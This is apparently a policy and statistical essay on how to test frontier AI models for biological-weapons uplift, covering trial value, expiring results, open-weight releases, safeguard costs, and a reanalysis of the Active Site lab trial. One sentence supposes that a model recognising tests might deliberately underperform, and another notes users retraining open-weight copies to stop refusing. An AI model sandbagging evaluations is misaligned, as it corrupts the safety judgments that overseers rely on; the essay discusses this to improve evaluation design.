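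The usual reply is that a positive result stays informative after newer models come out. If a trial shows that a model gives novices substantial uplift, its more capable successors and other companies' models, once they catch up, probably will too. A developer could remove hazardous material from the training data, or a new model could give worse advice on one kind of task. These possibilities are good reasons to retest a model before relaxing its safeguards, but they don't make the earlier warning useless.

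A null result doesn't carry over in this way, because a better model might succeed where the old one failed. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that new models will cross the threshold, spread evenly over the year. After a null result from Test C, the probability that the current model has crossed it falls to 0.28%. The probability for the newest model then rises back above the break-even point of 1.25% after about ten weeks. Even after a null result from a perfect test, it would reach that point in only about three months. If the annual chance were 2%, it would take nearly six months after a null result from Test C.

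Slow trials are better suited to giving an early warning than to justifying weaker safeguards. In the worked example, only a clear result can change the decision at a prior of 5%, and clear results expire. At a prior of 1%, only a flag can change it, and a flag would still apply to the next year's models. At that prior, Test C would be worth about $0.35B in its first year if it took six months. It could be worth another $0.70B the next year, if the developer would otherwise have gone back to a prior of 1%.

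Part of a null result can also stay useful. Righetti notes that the Active Site trial settled much of the disagreement about what novices can do without AI. That baseline should change slowly, provided future control groups really work without AI, so later trials can be compared with it.

Results can also expire while a model stays the same, because users find better ways to get help from it. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes a 2025 rule for this, which required Anthropic to repeat its full tests when a model was notably more capable than the last one tested. A model met that description if it performed as though it had at least four times as much effective computing power, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's ability had accumulated. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so Anthropic ran only voluntary automated tests. The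 six-month limit is a reasonable precaution, but in the calculation above a clear result could expire well before then.

The results of safeguard tests also go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. SecureBio now regularly repeats its test of refusals, because a developer's report describes the safeguards only as they were at launch.

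### Adding delay to the worked example

Suppose now that a model stays in use for 12 months, that Test A gives its result immediately, and that Test C takes some time. The prior is 5%, safeguards cost $1B a year, and they avert $80B a year in harm if the model is dangerous. The developer keeps its safeguards until a test clears the model. If Test C takes *t* months, its value falls from $0.71B to

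$0.71B × (1 − *t*/12).

A developer that runs both tests can act on Test A at first, then switch to Test C's answer when it arrives.

| Time Test C takes | Test A alone | Test C alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time | $0.27B | $0.71B | $0.71B |
| 3 months | $0.27B | $0.53B | $0.60B |
| 6 months | $0.27B | $0.35B | $0.49B |
| 9 months | $0.27B | $0.18B | $0.38B |
| 12 months | $0.27B | zero | $0.27B |

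Test A is better than Test C alone if Test C takes more than about seven months, or just over 60% of the model's life. If a developer replaces a model after ten weeks, Test C would have to finish within about six weeks to remain the better choice. In the Active Site trial, the laboratory work alone took eight weeks.

Running both tests is better than running either alone at every delay between the two extremes. With a six-month wait, adding Test A to Test C is worth about $135M, far more than any benchmark costs. But the gain depends on being able to put the safeguards back if Test C finds that a model is dangerous. Of 1,000 models like this one, Test A would wrongly clear five dangerous ones, and Test C would later catch nearly all of them. By then, each would have spent six months without safeguards, which the table counts as a cost.

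These figures assume that the two tests make independent errors, so Test C is as likely to catch a dangerous model that Test A missed as one that Test A caught. At a prior of 5%, this assumption makes no difference, because the developer should follow Test C whatever Test A found. At a prior of 20%, neither test is worth anything alone. If their errors are independent, however, clear results from both reduce the probability of danger to 0.19%, and the pair would be worth about $0.45B a year once both results were in. If Test A also misses every dangerous model that Test C misses, two clear results leave a probability of 1.8%, and the pair is worth nothing. A model that recognises tests and deliberately underperforms could produce this kind of shared error.

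The cost of waiting also depends on what the developer does in the meantime. In this example, keeping the safeguards costs about $83M a month, while leaving them off costs $333M a month in expected harm. A developer can release a model with strong safeguards, run the trial, and relax the safeguards later if the result is reassuring. The EPA's comparison left out this option, which makes a slow test much easier to justify.

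### Releases that can't be reversed

Righetti's case for testing some models after release depends on being able to correct a mistake. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift than expected. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but not if the company can't undo the release, the possible harm in those months is too great, or the next trial is too far off.

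After an open-weight release, in which anyone can download the model, a developer has little opportunity to correct a mistake. Classifiers and access controls on the developer's servers don't protect a copy on someone else's computer, and users can retrain that copy to stop refusing requests. The developer can withdraw the download, but it can't delete the copies that people already have.

In the worked example with a six-month Test C, a developer that couldn't reinstate its safeguards should ignore a clear result from Test A and wait. The two tests together would then be worth $0.35B, the same as Test C alone, instead of $0.49B. The example understates the difference for an open-weight model, because people can keep using a dangerous copy, and finding better ways to use it, long after its developer has replaced it. A developer planning an open-weight release therefore has a much stronger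 reason to wait for the slow test and to leave a margin for later improvements.

Decisions about models on a company's own servers aren't fully reversible either. Someone who obtained useful advice before the company tightened its safeguards still has that advice. The company also can't deploy safeguards it hasn't built, and Righetti says that recent classifiers for biological and other weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. If the developer in the example started building safeguards only after Test C flagged the model, they might not be ready for much of the remaining six months. He therefore recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

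### Precautionary decisions in 2025

Developers had to make this kind of decision before any large laboratory trial had results. In May 2025, about a month before the Active Site trial began, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. The company had run uplift trials on planning an attack, sessions with expert red-teamers, and seven sets of questions or tasks, including LAB-Bench, virology problems and evading DNA screening. Together, the results weren't enough to rule out the uplift Anthropic was worried about.

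OpenAI made a similar choice on July 17, halfway through the trial. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card* covers a model that can browse the web, run code and carry out long research tasks. OpenAI decided to treat the model as having High capability in biology and chemistry, and activated the safeguards for that rating.

The null result from Active Site was too weak to show that these decisions were mistakes. More importantly, neither company could have known the result when it made its decision. If each had released its model without safeguards while waiting for the result, it would have accepted the risk for seven to nine months to avoid the much smaller burden of safeguards.

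### Decisions in autumn 2026

By 2026, Anthropic routinely applied strong safeguards, and the open question was whether its models could help with new weapons, a level it calls CB-2. CB-1 covers help with known weapons. In June, the company judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's system card for both versions of the model, calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and adds that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant uplift to well-resourced attackers.

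Anthropic relied partly on earlier models when it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Opus 5.5 shared several weaknesses with Mythos 5.1, and its results on the company's tests differed only modestly from that model's. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and 5.1.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is a sensible way to extend a recent result, since a full set of expert exercises for every release would take too long. But if each model is only slightly better than the last, a developer could keep concluding that little has changed while the improvements add up, until a model has crossed the threshold. Regular comparison with a fixed standard would reduce this risk, but automated tests for CB-2 are scarce. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, written after the release of Mythos 5.1, found that the newest such test dated from May.

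In November, Anthropic repeated an exercise with Mythos 5.2 in which teams of experts used the model for 16 hours. Mowshowitz quotes the main findings. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another involved rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days in the Opus 5.5 exercise seven weeks earlier. But no plan so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing research and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

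The estimated speed-up rose from about four times to more than seven, assuming an eight-hour working day, which is a large change for seven weeks. But feasibility scores were low, and this is the better reason to think that the model can't yet replace scarce experts, because producing an unworkable plan faster is of limited use. Most participants also said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model, but this adds little to the estimate that the work would take 15 days without it. Mowshowitz doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before release. Doing so would require measuring feasibility often, and the exercise depends on experts' time.

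Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how the company limited the consequences of misjudging how dangerous a model is. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biological safeguards. Mythos is the same model with fewer restrictions, and organisations doing biomedical research have to apply for it. Anthropic can therefore release the model before it has settled how dangerous it is, and still give some legitimate researchers fuller access.

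### The cost of precaution

Strong safeguards allow a quicker release but make a model less useful for some harmless requests. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly. When the safeguards detected a restricted topic, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic acknowledged that this would sometimes happen with harmless requests, but said the safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

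An average over all users can hide how often safeguards interrupt biologists. If one session in 50 were about biology and the safeguards interrupted half of those, the overall interruption rate would rise by only one percentage point. Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the range of biology questions sent to the weaker model was sometimes comically broad.

Two months after the launch, Anthropic began blocking about 85% fewer biology requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the aim was to cut false alarms, and that virology and toxicology remained off limits. Much of the burden therefore still fell on researchers in those fields. Vetted access helps some of them, but is probably less useful to a student than to an established laboratory.

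Specialists with PhDs wrote the 542 prompts in SecureBio's test, which range from topics that SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to ask about to a small group that it would restrict completely. In early November 2026, the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Many of these prompts are deliberately borderline, so the model should answer a larger share of ordinary biology questions.

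Nobody has published a figure for what these refusals cost in lost research. The $1B in the worked example is only an illustration, but it shows how much could be gained from more precise safeguards. If an 85% cut in blocked requests reduced the cost of safeguards by the same proportion, that cost would fall to $0.15B a year. At a prior of 5%, the change would be worthwhile as long as the looser safeguards let through less than about 21% of the harm that the original ones averted. At a prior of 20%, the limit would be about 5%.

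Cheaper safeguards also make tests less valuable. If safeguards cost $0.15B and still averted all $80B of harm, the developer should keep them whenever the probability of danger was above 0.19%. Even if Test C found no danger, the probability would still be 0.28%, so none of the three tests would change the decision at a prior of 5%. Perfect information would be worth only $0.14B, down from $0.95B. A developer with safeguards this cheap might gain more from paying engineers to reduce false alarms than from paying for another trial.

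## Using cheap tests to predict realistic ones

Laboratory trials are too slow to repeat for every new model, and benchmarks don't show how much a model would help someone doing the lab work. In its essay on the hierarchy of evidence, SecureBio proposes combining the two methods. Researchers would run a few realistic trials, find out which cheap measurements predicted people's success in them, and take those measurements on every new model. SecureBio calls such a measurement a *correlate of uplift* and expects it to cost roughly a tenth as much as a trial.

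The method depends on records of participants' questions and the models' answers. Suppose many participants fail because model A's answers don't include a warning about a common mistake. Researchers can write a benchmark task about that mistake and run it on model B. If B's answer includes the warning, B may provide more uplift at that step. Researchers can also check whether the difference between two models' scores matches the difference in their uplift. A commenter on the essay suggested trying this with Active Site's chat logs, but warned that it would require many assumptions.

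### Substitute measures in medicine

The idea comes from vaccine research, where a *correlate of protection* is an easily measured immune response that predicts whether a vaccine will prevent disease. For influenza, adults with a certain level of antibodies have roughly half the usual risk of infection. American regulators have approved some new flu vaccines based on antibody levels, provided the manufacturer later confirmed the benefit in a trial. Flu strains change too quickly for a full trial of every updated vaccine, and AI developers similarly release new models too quickly for a full trial of each one.

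A plausible substitute measurement can also mislead. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already reduced. Over about ten months, patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo (63 of 755, compared with 26 of 743).

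In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions for a good substitute. It must respond to the treatment, predict the real outcome, and capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. The last condition is

P(outcome | substitute, treatment) = P(outcome | substitute).

This means that doctors who know the value of the substitute can't predict the outcome any better by also knowing which treatment the patient received. Extra heartbeats did not meet this condition because the drugs also affected the heart in other ways.

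For AI, the condition means that two models with the same score should give people the same uplift. That could easily be false, because one model might explain its answers clearly while another gives so much detail that the answers are hard to find, as o1 did in the Los Alamos study. A benchmark that marks only whether the answer is right wouldn't measure this difference.

### What the Active Site transcripts showed

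In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, used Active Site's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to study why AI hadn't helped more. They looked at molecular cloning, the one task in which the AI group did slightly worse than the internet-only group. To succeed, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a bank of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. The researchers focused on this choice, which could be made entirely at a computer, and expected that a model given enough context would get it right.

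In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, 56 of them requested the correct ones, and only 12 completed the task. It therefore looked as if 44 people had chosen correctly and then failed at the bench, which would make the success rate for the hands-on step 21% (12 of 56).

But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of which were correct. The notebooks showed which fragments they used in their last attempt.

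| Outcome for the AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong fragments | 27 |
| Used the right fragments but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used a workable combination and method, but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people therefore had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded, or 41%.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends examining AI safety evaluations like any scientific experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. The original coding measured whether a request included the right fragments, so it supports the claim that 56 people had them available, but not that they knew which ones to use.

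The correction doesn't change the trial's main result, which depends on finished products. Hong and colleagues had already reported that models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. The reanalysis adds an estimate of how many people such errors could have stopped.

### How far to trust the 41% figure

Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper limit, because nobody can know whether the people with unworkable plans would have failed at the lab work anyway. The 29 people who chose workable plans were probably more careful or more capable than the others, and people who succeeded at one task in the trial tended to succeed at others. If everyone had started with a workable plan, the success rate would probably have been below 41%.

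Using each person's last attempt also tends to raise the figure. Someone who began with the right fragments, made a mistake at the bench and then switched to the wrong fragments counts as having chosen badly, even though their first attempt failed for a practical reason. If five people did this, the figure would fall to 12 out of 34, or 35%. But people who found the right combination only in the last few days had little time to practise, which could make the figure too low. With 29 people, the 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 26% to 59%.

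The next table shows how much difference better advice could have made, assuming all 60 people who requested materials had a workable plan. It covers a range of assumptions about how well the 31 whose plans were actually unworkable would then have done in the lab.

| Success rate of those 31 people | Total successes | Success rate of the whole AI group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 16% |
| 21% | 19 | 25% |
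| 41% | 25 | 32% |

The internet-only group's success rate was 18%, so correct advice on this one decision might have made no difference or might have doubled the odds of success compared with that group.

To find out whether the models caused the errors, researchers need the same count for the internet-only group. Fourteen people in that group completed the task. If 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded at the bench, as in the AI group, about 34 people must have had one, five more than in the AI group. The models may therefore have made people's choices slightly worse, although a difference of five could easily be chance.

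### How 2026 models did

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes that mid-2025 models had made. The newer models also handled badly written prompts much better, which may matter more because novices often leave out facts that the author of a benchmark question would include. Novices' own questions are therefore a promising source of correlates, and running them on a new model costs very little.

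But old questions can't show what a person would do with a new answer. If the new model's first reply is different, the novice would probably ask something else next, and the rest of the recorded conversation no longer applies. The choice of questions can also make newer models look better than they are. Suppose two equally good models each get a random 30% of questions wrong. If researchers test the second model only on the questions the first got wrong, it will answer 70% of them correctly and seem much better than the first. A fair comparison also has to include questions the older model answered correctly.

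The results are still a good reason to run a new trial, and to expect more people to succeed at cloning. They are weaker evidence of how many would finish all three core tasks. Of the 12 people in the AI group who succeeded at cloning, four also completed the other two core tasks. If better advice increased the number who succeeded at cloning from 12 to 25, and a third of them finished all three tasks, the AI group's completion rate would be about 11%, compared with 6.6% for the internet-only group. A trial of the same size would have at most a one-in-four chance of detecting that difference. A repeat could therefore produce another null result even if the new models had fixed every error in the choice of fragments and method.

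Newer models might also help with cell culture or virus production, which would make an effect easier to detect. Either way, anyone repeating the study should register the choice of fragments and method as a separate outcome, and judge it by what people use rather than what they request.

### Is hands-on skill the main barrier?

Some people took the trial's null result as confirmation that the need for *tacit knowledge*, the know-how people gain through practice, protects us from novices. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* also describes a lack of skill, more than a lack of knowledge, as the main obstacle for many untrained people. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells better than text does, which could explain why both groups found YouTube so useful.

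Jia and colleagues object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. Learning to follow a whole protocol and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to adapt a protocol to new conditions takes months to years. The only skill that consistently takes years to learn is diagnosing undocumented failures, and they argue that the simplest route to misuse doesn't need it.

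They support this with the number of people who learn laboratory work. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students enter the iGEM synthetic biology competition each year. These figures show that ordinary people can learn the skills, but most of these students had teachers, colleagues and a working laboratory, so the Active Site trial is better evidence about people working alone.

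The transcripts suggest that both barriers matter. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 used a plan that couldn't work, and 17 of the 29 with a workable plan also failed. Each barrier therefore stopped roughly half of the people who reached it, though some of the 17 may have failed because of bad advice at a later step or a lack of time rather than a lack of manual skill.

The two barriers differ most in how long they are likely to last. A new model can remove errors in planning as soon as it comes out, but an attacker who can't pay someone else to do the bench work has to build manual skill slowly. Removing one barrier also helps only the people whom the other doesn't stop. If 41% of people with a workable plan succeed, giving ten more people a workable plan produces about four more successes. A developer should therefore expect better advice to help some of the people who receive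 it, but not all.

### Why one trial can't establish a prediction rule

To predict uplift from a benchmark score, researchers need to know how much uplift changes when the score changes. The Active Site trial can't show this because it gives only one overall result. That result also doesn't correspond to any single benchmark score, because it comes from a mixture of models. OpenAI's models produced about 42% of the text measured in the trial, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in August, after the trial had started.

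A few more trials wouldn't be enough either. Suppose that every 10 points on a benchmark really add 5 percentage points to people's success rate, and that each new generation of models scores 15 points higher than the last. Each trial has 75 people per group and a task that about half of them complete. The standard error of each trial's uplift, σ, is then about 8 percentage points. The standard error of the estimated slope is

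σ / √Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²,

where *x*ᵢ is the benchmark score of the model in trial *i* and *x̄* is the average score.

| Number of trials | Typical 95% interval for the gain per 10 benchmark points |
|---|---|
| 1 | No estimate |
| 2 | −10 to 20 percentage points |
| 3 | −2.5 to 12.5 |
| 6 | 2.4 to 7.6 |

After three trials, researchers couldn't be confident that a higher benchmark score means more uplift at all. Six trials would give a useful estimate, but at two trials a year they would take three years, and models might have saturated the benchmark by then.

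A quicker approach is to test several generations of models in the same trial, with a separate group for each. Researchers can then compare the AI groups directly, because the tasks and the kind of participants are the same. Developers would have to keep old models available in a fixed form. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended such fixed versions, and also standard task libraries that different trials could share.

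Even with results from several generations of models, it would be hard to tell which benchmark predicts uplift. Models tend to improve at everything together, so scores on almost any test, even a chess test, would rise along with uplift. The most informative comparison would be between models with similar general ability but different biological knowledge, for example because one developer had removed hazardous material from its training data. A benchmark that tracks uplift only because all abilities rise together would give a wrong prediction for that developer's model.

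Researchers can learn more from each trial by predicting the results of individual steps. Active Site says that success rates were closer to 50% on individual tasks and subtasks than on the full sequence, which made differences easier to detect. A benchmark on choosing DNA fragments should predict how many participants choose the right ones, and recorded conversations can show whether they followed the model's advice. The harder benchmark tasks that Ellison and colleagues identified are also good candidates for predicting trial results, because their link to real-world risk is still theoretical and a trial could test it.

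Researchers should also publish their predictions before seeing the results. Suppose they have a trial of four models and 20 benchmarks that are unrelated to its results. Each benchmark has a one in 24 chance of ranking the models in the same order as the trial, so if the benchmarks are independent, there is a 57% chance that at least one does. Someone who looked for a predictive benchmark after the trial would therefore probably find one that matched only by luck. In a post for METR, Righetti says that registered predictions were a very useful reference point for the Active Site trial.

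Researchers also need access to other people's results. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees, and three of the studies were unlikely to be published, for commercial or security reasons. If developers publish mainly reassuring trials, a prediction rule based on published trials will make new models look safer than they are. A government institute could collect the unpublished results and check the rule against them.

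### A full testing programme

Combining SecureBio's proposal with Righetti's gives a programme of three kinds of test.

| Test | When to run it | Result that should lead to action |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, including any correlates | On every new model, before release | The model reaches the expert baseline, or can now do steps where models failed people in the last trial |
| Computer-based uplift trial | When benchmarks no longer rule out danger | Plans made with AI pass a level set in advance, such as fewer than 1.8 critical failures on average |
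| Laboratory uplift trial | About every six months, with several models | Uplift passes a level set in advance, such as 10 percentage points |

A developer can stop after the benchmarks if thorough testing shows that the model is clearly below the expert baseline. Leading models are no longer clearly below it, so for them benchmarks mainly show what has changed since the last trial. If a new model can do several steps that previously stopped people, the developer should keep strong safeguards and run a computer-based trial. Zhang and colleagues also call for interactive uplift tests alongside benchmarks. If the plans in the computer-based trial pass the chosen level, the model should go into the next laboratory trial, or into one held sooner if the jump is large.

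Righetti proposes running laboratory trials perhaps twice a year, and more often over time, to check the benchmark results that developers rely on between trials. SecureBio thinks researchers might manage one a year. A regular schedule also means that a team and a laboratory are ready when a worrying model appears.

If a laboratory trial finds substantial uplift, developers should strengthen the safeguards on every model that does at least as well as the trial's model on the cheap tests that correlate with uplift. A null result from a trial with enough statistical power could justify lighter safeguards for the models tested and for weaker ones, but not for a newer model that no longer makes the mistakes that held participants back.

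The organisers should choose a level of uplift that the trial can detect. The table uses the same formula as before, with a one-sided 5% test and 90% power.

| Level of uplift that triggers action | Success without and with AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10-point gain | 6.6% and 16.6% | 170 |
| 15-point gain | 6.6% and 21.6% | 90 |
| Fivefold gain | 5% and 25% | 50 |

Righetti's risk model uses the 10-point gain as a warning level, and the METR post gives 15 points as an example of a larger effect a future trial might find. The fivefold gain comes from Parry and colleagues, whose respondents associated it with about twice the risk of a human-caused outbreak. This gain is the easiest to detect, but a developer that waited for it would act only after the risk had roughly doubled. The 10-point gain gives an earlier warning, but a trial needs more than three times as many people to detect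 it.

Two laboratory trials a year at the price of Active Site's would cost $3.8M. Adding three computer-based trials at $0.5M each and one new benchmark at the price of VCT would bring the total to about $5.7M. If the laboratory trials had 170 people in each of two groups, at the same cost per person, the total would be about $10M. Six developers splitting this equally would each pay about $1M to $2M a year.

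Righetti suggests that developers or governments could pay for this. The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation supported the Active Site trial, so industry and philanthropy have already shared the cost once. Developers have a stake in the results, and one that disliked a result could stop paying. Multi-year commitments made before any results are known would reduce this problem. Government institutes could pay for work that is too sensitive to publish, and philanthropists could pay for new methods that no developer has agreed to use.

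### Where the programme would fail

The programme works worst for threats that no trial covers. The Active Site trial directly tested only whether novices could use AI to do known laboratory work. A correlate based on it might not predict well whether AI helps a team of experts design a new weapon. Righetti considers the trial informative about many other threats, partly because benchmark scores in different fields are highly correlated. But correlated scores don't mean that different people gain equally. An expert might have noticed the wrong advice that stopped many novices, and so gained more from the same model. Until someone runs trials with experts, developers have to judge these threats from benchmarks, expert exercises and forecasts, and should be slower to relax their safeguards.

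Even for novices, a laboratory trial is a substitute for the real outcome, because nobody can run a trial of actual attacks. Volunteers instead make a harmless virus in a supplied laboratory. Righetti says we don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects. A benchmark could therefore predict trial results perfectly and still estimate the risk poorly.

The relationship between scores and uplift can also change. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often fail to distinguish how well users do with AI today from how well they would do after several more years of practice. A rule for predicting uplift from scores, if based on novices in 2025, could underestimate uplift for people who have used AI throughout their education. It could also miss kinds of help that nobody in the original trial had, such as an AI agent that sends the work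 to an automated laboratory. Regular trials with new participants and current tools would reveal such changes, but up to six months after they happened.

Using a correlate to make decisions can make it less reliable, because a developer then has a reason to hold down its model's score. Outside testers could reduce this risk by keeping some tasks private and replacing them after each trial. They would also have to check that the new tasks predict uplift, which would make the correlate more expensive to maintain than an ordinary benchmark.

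Righetti limits the proposal for six-monthly trials to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. The developer of an open-weight model would need the laboratory result for that model, or for a more capable one, before releasing it.
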